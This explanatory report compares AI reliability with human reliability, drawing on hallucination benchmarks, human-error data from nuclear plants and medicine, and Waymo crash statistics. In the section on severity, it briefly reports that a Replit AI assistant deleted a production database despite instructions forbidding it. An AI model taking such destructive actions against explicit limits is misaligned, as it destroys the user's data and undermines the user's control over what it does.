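# How far AI is from human-level reliability, and the unsolved flaws behind the gap

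## What does it mean for an AI system to be reliable?

An AI system's reliability is how consistently it does what its developer or user intends, over repeated use and under varied conditions. Most of the current debate is about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and about the software agents that companies build on these models.

These models perform very unevenly. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's maintainers certified it a day later in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That same week Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company,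 ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models for general ability. But the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also reports that, of the questions Astra failed to answer correctly on its factual recall test, the model gave wrong answers to 59% and declined or only partly answered the rest.

These two facts are compatible because a proof checker rejects a faulty step before anyone relies on it, while a model that answers a factual question from memory has no such check.

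### Language models, agents and retrieval

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Developers train the network rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They run examples through it, measure how far its output is from the target, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey with over 100 expert contributors, divides this training into two stages.

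The first is pretraining. Developers feed the network a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and train it to predict how each passage continues, one word or piece of a word at a time. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" holds a lot of information as patterns spread across its weights, not in a table of facts where a missing entry would show up as a blank.

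Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. Developers may train it further on good examples and may also use reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards are often based on human raters' preferences for conversation, but can be based on an automatic check of the answer for mathematics and programming. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, which has helped most with mathematics, code and science.

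When someone asks the trained model a question, it computes a probability for every possible next word. The software typically picks one of the likely words at random, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore get different answers at different times.

Companies usually surround the model with other software. With retrieval, a program looks up documents and passes them to the model, which answers from them instead of from memory. This can supply a fact the model lacks, but the search may turn up the wrong document, and the model may misreport the right one. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The surrounding program carries out each action the model requests and returns the result, then the model chooses the next action, until the task is finished.

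Mistakes are more serious when they come from agents than from chatbots. A person can read a chatbot's wrong answer and reject it, but an agent's error may be a payment or a deleted file. Bengio and colleagues point out that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent is acting.

### Terms for success and failure

Several different properties go into reliability, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

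- Accuracy is the share of all questions or tasks that a system gets right. A model that answers 70 of 100 quiz questions correctly has an accuracy of 70%.
- A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. It may contradict a source that the user supplied: the contract gives 30 days' notice and the model's summary gives 60. Or the model may invent something with no source at all, such as a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that the airline never offered.
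- Abstention is declining to answer, or replying "I don't know", for instance when a user asks for the middle name of a village mayor.
- Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right.
- Consistency is getting the same result when someone runs the same task again. An agent that approves a refund on Monday should approve the identical request on Tuesday.
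- Robustness is holding up when the wording, the tools or the surroundings change. An agent lacks it if it can book a flight for "5 March" but fails when the website switches to "2026-03-05".

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the factual test on which Astra scored 59%, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 10, its hallucination rate is 20 out of 30, or 67%. Its wrong-answer share, meaning wrong answers as a share of all questions asked, is only 20%. The hallucination rate measures how often the model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer, while the wrong-answer share measures how often a user gets a false answer. Astra's 59% is a hallucination rate, so it does not mean that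 most of its answers were false.

### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Two systems could each process 90% of invoices correctly but differ in which ones they get wrong. One might fail on every handwritten invoice, a tenth of the total, and on no others. The other might fail on a random tenth.

If a system fails only on handwriting, an office that receives 1,000 invoices can send the 100 handwritten ones to a clerk and leave the other 900 to the system. As long as the clerk makes no mistakes, every invoice comes out right for a tenth of the labour of checking them all. If the system fails at random, its 100 errors could be anywhere in the pile. A clerk who checks half the invoices will find about half the errors, and would have to check every invoice to find them all.

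Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give a way to measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The tester runs each task several times and records *p*, the share of runs that succeed. The score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and the system's score is the average over all tasks. The system that fails only on handwriting scores 1, because *p* is always either 1 or 0 and the formula gives 1 in both cases. The system with random failures has a *p* of 0.9 on every task, so it scores 0.8², or 0.64. A system that succeeded half the time on every task would score 0. A system that failed every run would also score 1, so the measure is only useful alongside accuracy.

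The invoice example also depends heavily on the office knowing that handwriting causes the errors. If nobody has spotted the pattern, the system will repeat the same errors indefinitely, and running it again won't reveal them. Random errors can be reduced by running the system three times and taking the majority answer, which raises accuracy from 90% to about 97% if the errors are independent. Calibration and abstention matter because a stable pattern of failure is useful only when someone can find it or when the system flags its own doubtful cases.

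The severity of failures also matters. An accuracy score counts a misformatted date and a destroyed database as one failure each. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They measure harm separately and exclude it from their overall reliability score, because an average could hide the danger of a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

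*New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan that presents the research to a general audience, compares all this to what people expect of a reliable coworker. Such a coworker gets the same thing right today and tomorrow, copes with imperfect conditions, admits when they are unsure, and tends to make mistakes that others can fix.

Accuracy can rise while another of these qualities gets worse. When Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with the earlier Fable 5 on an older version of its factual test, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. That works out to roughly two more right answers and two more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the test's overall score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, stayed level. Whether the new model is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who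 asked.

These distinctions may stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. If a system failed once in a million tasks, few users would care whether the failures formed a pattern. Rabanser and colleagues take this argument seriously and mostly dispute how high accuracy must be. For agents that work alone where the stakes are high, they put the threshold between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it.

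### Counting in nines

Engineers often describe a success rate by its number of nines. A rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three.

| Nines | Success rate | Failures per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 99% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 100 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 10 |

Each row has a tenth of the failures of the row above, so each additional nine requires removing 90% of the remaining errors. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a much smaller gain than going from 90% to 99%, but both cut failures by the same proportion. For a success rate *p*, the number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − *p*). A rate of 95%, which has half the errors of 90%, is about 1.3 nines. Each halving of the errors adds only about 0.3 of a nine, so a developer has to halve them more than three times to gain a whole one.

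Rabanser and colleagues expect the move from 99% to 99.9% reliability to be about as hard as the move from 90% to 99%, and so on for each further step. They could be wrong in either direction. Later steps may be harder if developers fix the common failures first and are left with rare, unrelated ones, or easier if a single measure, such as an automatic check on every output, catches most of the remaining errors.

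Higher levels of reliability take more testing to prove. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. For five nines, or less than one failure in 100,000 tasks, the tester needs about 300,000.

Some uses of AI require less reliability than others. A programmer who reads each suggestion from a coding assistant can tolerate an occasional bad variable name, since it wastes only a few seconds. An agent that runs part of an industrial plant must be more reliable because nobody checks each of its actions.

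### Three meanings of "human-level"

People make mistakes too, so much of the debate is about whether AI is as reliable as a human. "A human" here can mean an average person, a trained expert, or an organisation in which people check one another's work, and these differ widely in reliability.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, experts with doctorates answer 65% correctly, according to Artificial Analysis, and skilled non-experts answer 34% correctly even with access to the web. A model that scored 50% would be well above human level if the standard is skilled non-experts, but well below it if the standard is experts. Even the experts missed about one in three of these questions, which were chosen for their difficulty.

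An organisation can be much more reliable than anyone who works in it. Suppose an employee makes an error in one case out of 100, and a reviewer catches nine errors in ten. One case in 1,000 then goes out wrong. A second, equally good reviewer reduces that to one in 10,000. Each review adds a nine to the organisation's reliability, taking it from 99% to 99.9% and then 99.99%, provided that the reviewers overlook different things, since a second reviewer who overlooks the same things as the first adds much less.

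Aviation takes this furthest. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A person working 2,000 hours a year would take 500,000 years to reach a billion, so the target makes sense only for a whole system of crews, mechanics, procedures and backup equipment.

The fair comparison depends on what the AI replaces. Someone who would otherwise have asked a friend is better off with any system more reliable than the friend. A clinic that uses a model in place of a radiologist should hold it to the radiologist's standard. The organisational standard is the easiest to overlook, because a company can remove the checks along with the worker. Suppose the company in the earlier example replaces the employee and both reviewers with a model that errs as often as the employee did. It can truthfully claim human-level accuracy, even though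 the errors that reach its customers rise from one case in 10,000 to one in 100.

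## How reliable are people at the tasks AI is given?

Trained people doing familiar work get roughly one step in 100 to one step in 1,000 wrong, which is 99% to 99.9% reliability, or two to three nines. They do much worse in bad conditions or on hard judgements, and better when someone else checks their work.

### Error rates for skilled work

The longest-running estimates come from human reliability analysis, a branch of engineering that predicts how often people will make mistakes in dangerous workplaces. Boring's *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (2012) traces it to work on nuclear weapons. Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories presented the first formal method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in 1962, and his group collected data on errors in weapons assembly. THERP later spread to nuclear power plants. An analyst breaks a job into small steps, looks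 up the chance of an error at each one, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and adds up the chances of all the ways the job could fail.

In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Kelly and Boring (2009) put ordinary human performance at between one error in 100 and one in 1,000. Exceptionally good performance reaches one in 10,000 or even one in 100,000, while poor performance is one in ten or worse. They note that hardware is typically much more reliable, and warn that regulators may be tempted to assume lower human error rates than people can achieve.

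A simplified successor to THERP, called SPAR-H, shows how much conditions matter. It starts from an error probability of 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies this by a factor for each condition. High stress doubles it and a highly complex task multiplies it by five, so an operator who has to diagnose a complex fault under high stress has a 1 in 10 chance of getting it wrong. If the operator also has little experience, the factor is another ten, and simple multiplication would make failure certain. When three or more conditions make errors more likely, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction:

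*P* = *P*₀*F* / (*P*₀(*F* − 1) + 1)

Here *P*₀ is the starting probability and *F* is the product of all the factors. For the inexperienced operator, *P*₀ is 0.01 and *F* is 100, which gives an error probability of about 50%.

These figures are rougher than the formula suggests. THERP's data came from control rooms, bomb-building and chemical plants, supplemented by expert opinion. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) recommended using its probabilities to compare designs within a plant and to make gross comparisons between plants. Those limited uses are a reason to read "one in 1,000" as an order of magnitude.

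Measurements do fall in the same range for simple, practised actions. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra) compiles error rates from industry and experiments for a newer method. In German nuclear plants, workers picked the wrong control on a panel 7 times in 8,058 and skipped a step in a familiar sequence 3 times in 3,067, both about one in 1,000. The true rates may be higher, since workers may have corrected some mistakes before anyone reported them.

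People do much worse on other tasks in the same collection. When pilots read back air traffic controllers' instructions, they got 3.6% of readbacks wrong if the transmission contained five key messages, 11% if it contained 11, 23% if it contained 15, and over 50% if it contained more than 20. In a laboratory experiment on a computerised procedure, participants lost their place at 2% of steps when they weren't interrupted, 4% after a three-second interruption, and 14% after a 22-second one.

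Misleading information can cause whole teams to fail. In one simulated emergency at a nuclear plant, seven out of ten crews failed to start backup cooling in time, partly because the water-level indicators misled them. Fourteen teams of analysts tried to predict how the crews would do. Most overlooked the problem with the indicators and predicted far fewer failures.

### Spreadsheets, diagnoses and quiz questions

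The nuclear figures are mostly for single steps. A finished office task contains many steps, so it is much more likely to contain an error. Raymond Panko's review *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) found mistakes in 1% or more of formula cells even after careful development. If errors are independent, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas and a 1% error rate has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. In the audits Panko collected, almost nine out of ten spreadsheets in use contained errors.

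Error rates in medicine depend on which patients the researchers count. *The Frequency of Diagnostic Errors in Outpatient Care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) combined three studies of medical records and estimated that about 5% of American adults who use outpatient care, or 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error each year. Most of those patients had common complaints. Doctors are wrong much more often on harder cases, where specialists do clearly better. In *ChatGPT in the diagnosis and management of complex polyneuropathies*, the leading diagnosis given by neurologists who did not specialise in nerve disease was correct in 63% of real cases. When the researchers also counted the neurologists' alternative diagnoses, non-specialists reached 77.5% and specialists 90.2%.

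People also make mistakes when they look up simple facts. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) describes SimpleQA, an OpenAI test made of short questions with a single correct answer. Two people answered each question independently, and the company kept only questions on which they agreed. A third person with access to the web then answered 1,000 of them and matched the agreed answer 94.4% of the time. The researchers traced about half of the mismatches to that person's mistakes or faulty grading, and the other half to flaws in the questions. The third person therefore got up to about 3% of the answers wrong.

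The answer keys of other tests contain more errors than that, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, have errors in the question or the official answer.

Margondai and colleagues also give an example of the difference between one person and many. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles designed to be unfamiliar to anyone who attempts them. People succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, but essentially every puzzle was solved by at least some people. An AI system that solved 80% of the puzzles would have a higher success rate than the average across human attempts, but would still solve far fewer than a group of people could between them.

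### How much a second check adds

A reviewer adds a full nine of reliability only by catching errors the first person missed, and an ambiguous form or a faulty gauge may mislead them both. Human reliability analysts call this dependence, and the SPAR-H method gives formulas for it. If a checker working independently has an error probability of *P*, the probability that the checker fails after the first person has failed is (1 + 19*P*)/20 for low dependence, (1 + 6*P*)/7 for moderate dependence and (1 + *P*)/2 for high dependence.

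Suppose a worker makes a mistake in 1 case out of 100, and a checker working independently misses 1 mistake in 100.

| Dependence between worker and checker | Mistakes the checker misses | Mistakes left per 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10 |
| Low | 6% | 60 |
| Moderate | 15% | 151 |
| High | 50.5% | 505 |
| Complete | 100% | 1,000 |

With no checker, 1,000 mistakes would remain. SPAR-H rates the dependence between a task and its check by whether the same crew does both, how close together they are in time and place, and whether the check offers any new information. A later check by a different crew has low dependence. If the same crew immediately repeats the task in the same place, SPAR-H treats the dependence as complete and gives the check no credit.

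Adding more checkers soon stops helping much. SPAR-H treats a third failure in a row as at least moderately dependent on the earlier ones, and a fourth as highly dependent. In the example, a first checker with low dependence leaves 60 mistakes per 100,000 cases, a second leaves about 9, and a third about 5.

An experiment on data entry shows how much an independent check can reduce errors. In *Preventing human error* (2011), Barchard and Pace had 195 students type in 30 sheets of data each. One group typed everything twice and resolved any differences, another typed it once and checked it by eye, and the rest typed it once without checking. The students who checked by eye made about 30 times as many errors as those who typed everything twice, and did not do significantly better than those who didn't check at all. People tend to see what they expect when they reread their own work, but they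 rarely make the same typing mistake twice in the same place.

Even good systems of checks leave some errors to be found by chance. Xing and colleagues cite an analysis of 17 human errors at nuclear plants. Scheduled tests found nine, five were discovered only when someone needed the equipment, and people found the other three by chance.

### AI against doctors and other professionals

AI and people have been compared directly on diagnosis more often than on most other tasks. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians* (Takita et al., 2025) pooled 83 studies published between June 2018 and June 2024. The AI models averaged 52.1% accuracy, which was 15.8 percentage points lower than expert physicians (*p* = 0.007). Their accuracy differed from that of non-expert physicians by only 0.6 points, a difference well within chance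 (*p* = 0.93).

The pooled result is weaker evidence than its size suggests, partly because the models are old. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* points out that most of the 83 studies did not report in a standard way how the researchers worded their instructions to the models, so Takita and colleagues could not tell how much of the shortfall came from poor instructions.

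AI has done better in individual trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Graders scored the reasoning without knowing which group had produced each answer. Physicians with ordinary reference tools had a median score of 74%, against 76% for those who could also consult GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than physicians using ordinary tools, but with so few participants the plausible range was 2 to 30 points.

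Margondai and colleagues report a much wider gap from 2025. A Microsoft system that coordinates several AI models correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The journal publishes these cases because they are unusually difficult, and the physicians were generalists who could not use a search engine or ask a colleague. Doctors' error rate was 80% in this study, compared with about 5% a year in ordinary outpatient care. Both figures are legitimate, but the first does not represent human diagnostic accuracy in general, because almost no patient is ever diagnosed under those conditions.

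All of these results come from models that have since been replaced. Even Margondai and colleagues' 2026 review relied largely on comparisons from 2023 to 2025, because a trial with human participants takes longer to run and publish than a company takes to release its next model. The later results favour AI more strongly, so the 15.8-point deficit that Takita and colleagues found is probably out of date. None of these studies compared current models with specialists on ordinary patients, who arrive with vague complaints instead of a tidy written summary.

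Outside medicine, OpenAI's GDPval test compares models with professionals who average 14 years' experience. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations, and each task requires a finished product such as a report. Other professionals graded the work without knowing who had produced it. According to Margondai and colleagues, graders rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the human work in just under half of the tasks, although the graders often disagreed with one another.

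### Driverless cars

Driving has the best data of any task that both people and AI do at scale, since governments count crashes and estimate miles driven. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, publishes its own comparison with human drivers. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They were in about three crashes involving a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 that would be expected of human drivers over the same distance.

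Waymo calculated the crash rate for human drivers from police records in the areas where its cars operate. It gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ from place to place. On this measure, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. For its own cars, Waymo counts every injury crash they are in, whoever was at fault.

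Waymo's most important adjustment was to raise the human rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would still be large, at about 74%.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, had broadly similar results. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, although their rate in Austin was higher.

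These miles are limited evidence of how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on city roads mapped in advance. Deaths are also too rare to compare with confidence. At the American rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance. The human figures include drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers alone, but nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover.

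The comparison also leaves out freeways. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets.

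### Mistakes a person would not make

The freeway incident is consistent with the 82% figure, because it involved no injuries and happened on a type of road that the figure doesn't cover. But almost any licensed driver would have understood that a line of patrol cars meant they had to stop. A system can have far fewer crashes than people overall and still fail in a situation that people find easy.

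Waymo's crash data show a milder version of the same difference. This table compares its injury crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hits the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
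| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Rear-end collisions make up about a sixth of human drivers' crashes but about half of Waymo's. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its share includes cases in which someone else drove into one of its cars. Waymo's improvement over human drivers varies by type of crash.

The kind of error matters even when the total is lower, partly because many copies of a system can fail together. If 1,000 human drivers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of blocking a road on any given day, one road is blocked per day on average, and the city can manage. If 1,000 driverless cars instead share a fault that stops all of them together once every 1,000 days, the average is the same, but the city has no trouble for years and then has 1,000 blocked roads on the same afternoon. Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction can reach every car, while teaching one driver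 doesn't improve the others.

Another reason is that people have built their workplaces around human mistakes. A commenter in the online discussion *Reliability is way more important than people realized* argues that jobs developed partly to limit the damage from human errors. Accountants look for swapped digits because people swap digits. Clerks mistype invoice numbers but rarely invent invoices, so an office may have no procedure for catching a complete and plausible record of a purchase that never happened.

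Schneier on Security's *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* argues that people's errors cluster around topics they know little about, and often come with some sign of their ignorance, while a language model may fail on any topic and be just as confident when it does. A model that handles calculus well might still claim that cabbages eat goats. If so, a manager can't use what the model does well to decide where to check for errors.

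"Random" is probably too strong a word for these failures. Waymo's cars failed together because they had something in common, and a model that fails on a certain phrasing may do so every time. The failures are better described as occurring where human experience wouldn't lead someone to look. People are also less predictable than the argument implies, as the analysts who misjudged those nuclear crews learned. Still, human reliability analysts can treat stress, interruptions and poor training as warning signs because decades of research have linked them to human error. Users of language models have far less evidence to help them anticipate errors.

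How much this concern matters depends on whether anyone measures the harm. On city streets, Waymo's injury count includes both strange crashes and ordinary ones, and the total is still much lower than for human drivers. Rejecting the cars because their remaining crashes look odd would mean accepting about 840 more injury crashes over the same distance. In most office work nobody keeps such a count, so a low error rate on a test is less reassuring. The test may miss the unfamiliar errors or fail to measure the harm they do.

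People may also tolerate fewer mistakes from AI than from humans. The essay *It's easier to forgive a human than a robot* notes that human doctors make mistakes all the time, and asks how many patients a medical AI company could misdiagnose before lawsuits put it out of business. An AI system may have to be considerably better than people before hospitals or insurers accept it.

### Do models hallucinate less than people?

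In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters he suspected that AI models probably hallucinate less than humans, but in more surprising ways (TechCrunch, *Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans*, 2025). He added that this depends on how one measures it.

Whether a person or a model seems more reliable can depend on the measure. Suppose both are asked 100 difficult factual questions and can't look anything up. The person knows little about most of the subjects and usually says so.

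| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 8 | 70 |
| Wrong | 2 | 20 |
| Declined | 90 | 10 |
| Wrong-answer share | 2% | 20% |
| Hallucination rate | 2% | 67% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 20% | 22% |

The person in this invented example states a tenth as many falsehoods as the model, but is hardly more trustworthy when they answer, and is much less useful. If they had to answer every question, they would do far worse than the model. Real people are also overconfident, so they would decline to answer less often than they should.

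A proper test of Amodei's claim would give people and current models the same questions, the same access to reference material and the same freedom to say "I don't know". The questions would be ones that people really ask, and the participants would include experts as well as members of the public. To test the "surprising" part, the researchers could ask other people to predict which questions the participants and the models would get wrong. If they predicted the human errors much better than the models' errors, Amodei would be right about that part.

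None of the comparisons above meets these conditions. The SimpleQA check measured people who could search the web, so comparing them with a model answering from memory would be unfair to the model. The *New England Journal* cases were instead unfair to the doctors. Diagnostic studies also count wrong conclusions, and a doctor who misreads real symptoms makes a different mistake from a model that invents a symptom or a medical paper.

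Amodei's claim about frequency is therefore unproven. It is plausible for hard questions that people feel obliged to answer, but doubtful for questions where a sensible person would admit ignorance or look up the answer. The claim about surprise has more support, from the freeway closure and the kinds of error that Schneier on Security describes. But these are examples, and calculating a rate would require a count like the one Waymo keeps for crashes.

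## How often do current models state falsehoods?

The leading models of autumn 2026 give false answers to between 2% and 22% of difficult questions that they have to answer from memory. The range is wide mainly because some models decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong, while others guess. Tests of everyday use give figures in between. When researchers put voters' questions to seven chatbots before the US midterm elections, about 5% of the answers contained a clear factual error, and 14% of the answers on how to vote were wrong or out of date.

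### How AA-Omniscience works

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, the recall test on which GPT-6.2 Astra had a 59% hallucination rate. The company argued in its announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that earlier tests had made hallucination worse, because a test with no penalty for wrong answers encourages developers to build models that attempt every question. The new test, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in a paper also called *AA-Omniscience*, is meant to measure both how much a model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know.

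The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics. They fall into six domains: business, humanities and social sciences, health, law, software engineering, and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the procedure:

1. The company puts each question to the model once. The model has no web search or other tools, and it writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list.
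2. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, compares the response with the official answer and grades it as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.
3. The company subtracts the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones. This net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0.

A correct answer gains a point and a wrong one loses a point, so a model with probability *p* of being right gains 2*p* − 1 points on average by answering. That is positive only when *p* is above one half, so a model gets its best net score by answering when it is more likely to be right than wrong and declining otherwise.

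The company reports the hallucination rate separately. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so it can rise even when the model gives no more wrong answers than before. A model that gets 50 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40 has a rate of 10 out of 50, or 20%. If its successor correctly answers 20 of the 40 declined questions and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 10 out of 30, or 33%, even though the successor is better for users.

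Artificial Analysis argues that testing models without web search is still relevant, even though most chatbots now have it, because a model needs some knowledge to search well. Someone who asks about "MCP" in software usually means the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. A model without this knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find pages on the wrong subject.

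### What version 1.1 changed

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It dropped the 600 questions it had published, along with others that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. It also wrote new questions and corrected others that were ambiguous or contained errors. Most models score lower on the new version. Artificial Analysis attributes this to the changes to the questions, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

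The company has also published a sample of the new questions. When version 1.1 came out, the average difference between scores on the published and private questions was only 0.2 points across 86 models. If a later model does much better on the published ones, its developer may have trained it on them.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 15% on the old version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and has a rate of 4% on the new one. Corrections to the official answers may be part of the reason. Small errors in a test matter most for the models that make the fewest mistakes. Argon gave about 8 wrong answers per 100 questions on the old version. If three of those were right answers marked wrong because of a faulty key, correcting the key would remove more than a third of Argon's errors. The same three corrections would make little difference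 to a model with 24 wrong answers.

### Two models with the same score

This table shows how three models would do on 100 questions from version 1.1. The figures are rounded, and some are calculated from the scores that Artificial Analysis publishes.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 | 48 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 | 2 |
| Declined or answered in part | 10 | 36 | 50 |
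| Net score | 46 | 54 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% | 4% |
| Wrong answers as a share of full answers | 24% | 7% | 4% |

Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same net score, but Fable 5.1 gives about ten times as many wrong answers. It answers 40 more questions than Argon and gets half of those extra answers right, so the 20 right answers offset the 20 wrong ones. The extra answers may still be useful to someone who can check them quickly, since right answers to obscure questions are hard to find, but for someone who can't check them, each is as likely to be wrong as right.

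If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right answer does good, Fable 5.1 is worth 68 − 22*c* per 100 questions and Argon is worth 48 − 2*c*. The two are equal when *c* is 1, the value used in the net score. Someone looking for ideas to follow up might set *c* at 0.5, which gives Fable 5.1 a lead of 57 to 47. A pharmacist checking a dose might set it at 10, which makes Argon worth 28 and Fable 5.1 worth −152, far worse than having no model.

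Carbon's value is about 59 − 5*c*, so it is the best of the three when *c* is between roughly 0.5 and 4, a range that covers a lot of ordinary office work.

Even Artificial Analysis uses more than one scoring rule. In its Intelligence Index, accuracy counts for 10% of the total, and 100% minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5%. Argon earns about 9.6 of those 15 points and Fable 5.1 about 8.4, although their net scores are level.

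### The newest models

Carbon has the highest net score on the company's results page for version 1.1, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since.

Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra second. If Astra outranks Fable 5.1, it must get at least about 68% of the questions right. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, is 59% at the setting that lets it reason longest. It would then answer at most about 19 questions in 100 wrongly. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol has a slightly lower hallucination rate, 55%. Both rates are about five times Carbon's.

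Fable 5.2's first place doesn't show how often it is wrong. Fable 5.1 also led on accuracy, yet more than a fifth of its responses were false. The scores for Anthropic's Fable models partly reflect an older model, which answers some of the requests that Anthropic's safety system flags. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the original Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across the whole index, mostly on scientific questions.

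Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* claims that the company's newest model has its lowest fabrication rate so far in internal tests on Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents. Inventing things during a coding task is a different failure from misremembering a fact, so this claim can't be compared with Carbon's 11% or Argon's 4%.

### The trend since November 2025

When the test launched, all but three of the models Artificial Analysis tested gave more wrong answers than right. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a net score of only 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. This table tracks some of the leading models on the original version of the test, with results again rounded and given per 100 questions.

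| Model | Released | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53 | 41 | 88% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 55 | 22 | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 73% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63 | 19 | 51% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 50 | 8 | 15% | 42 |

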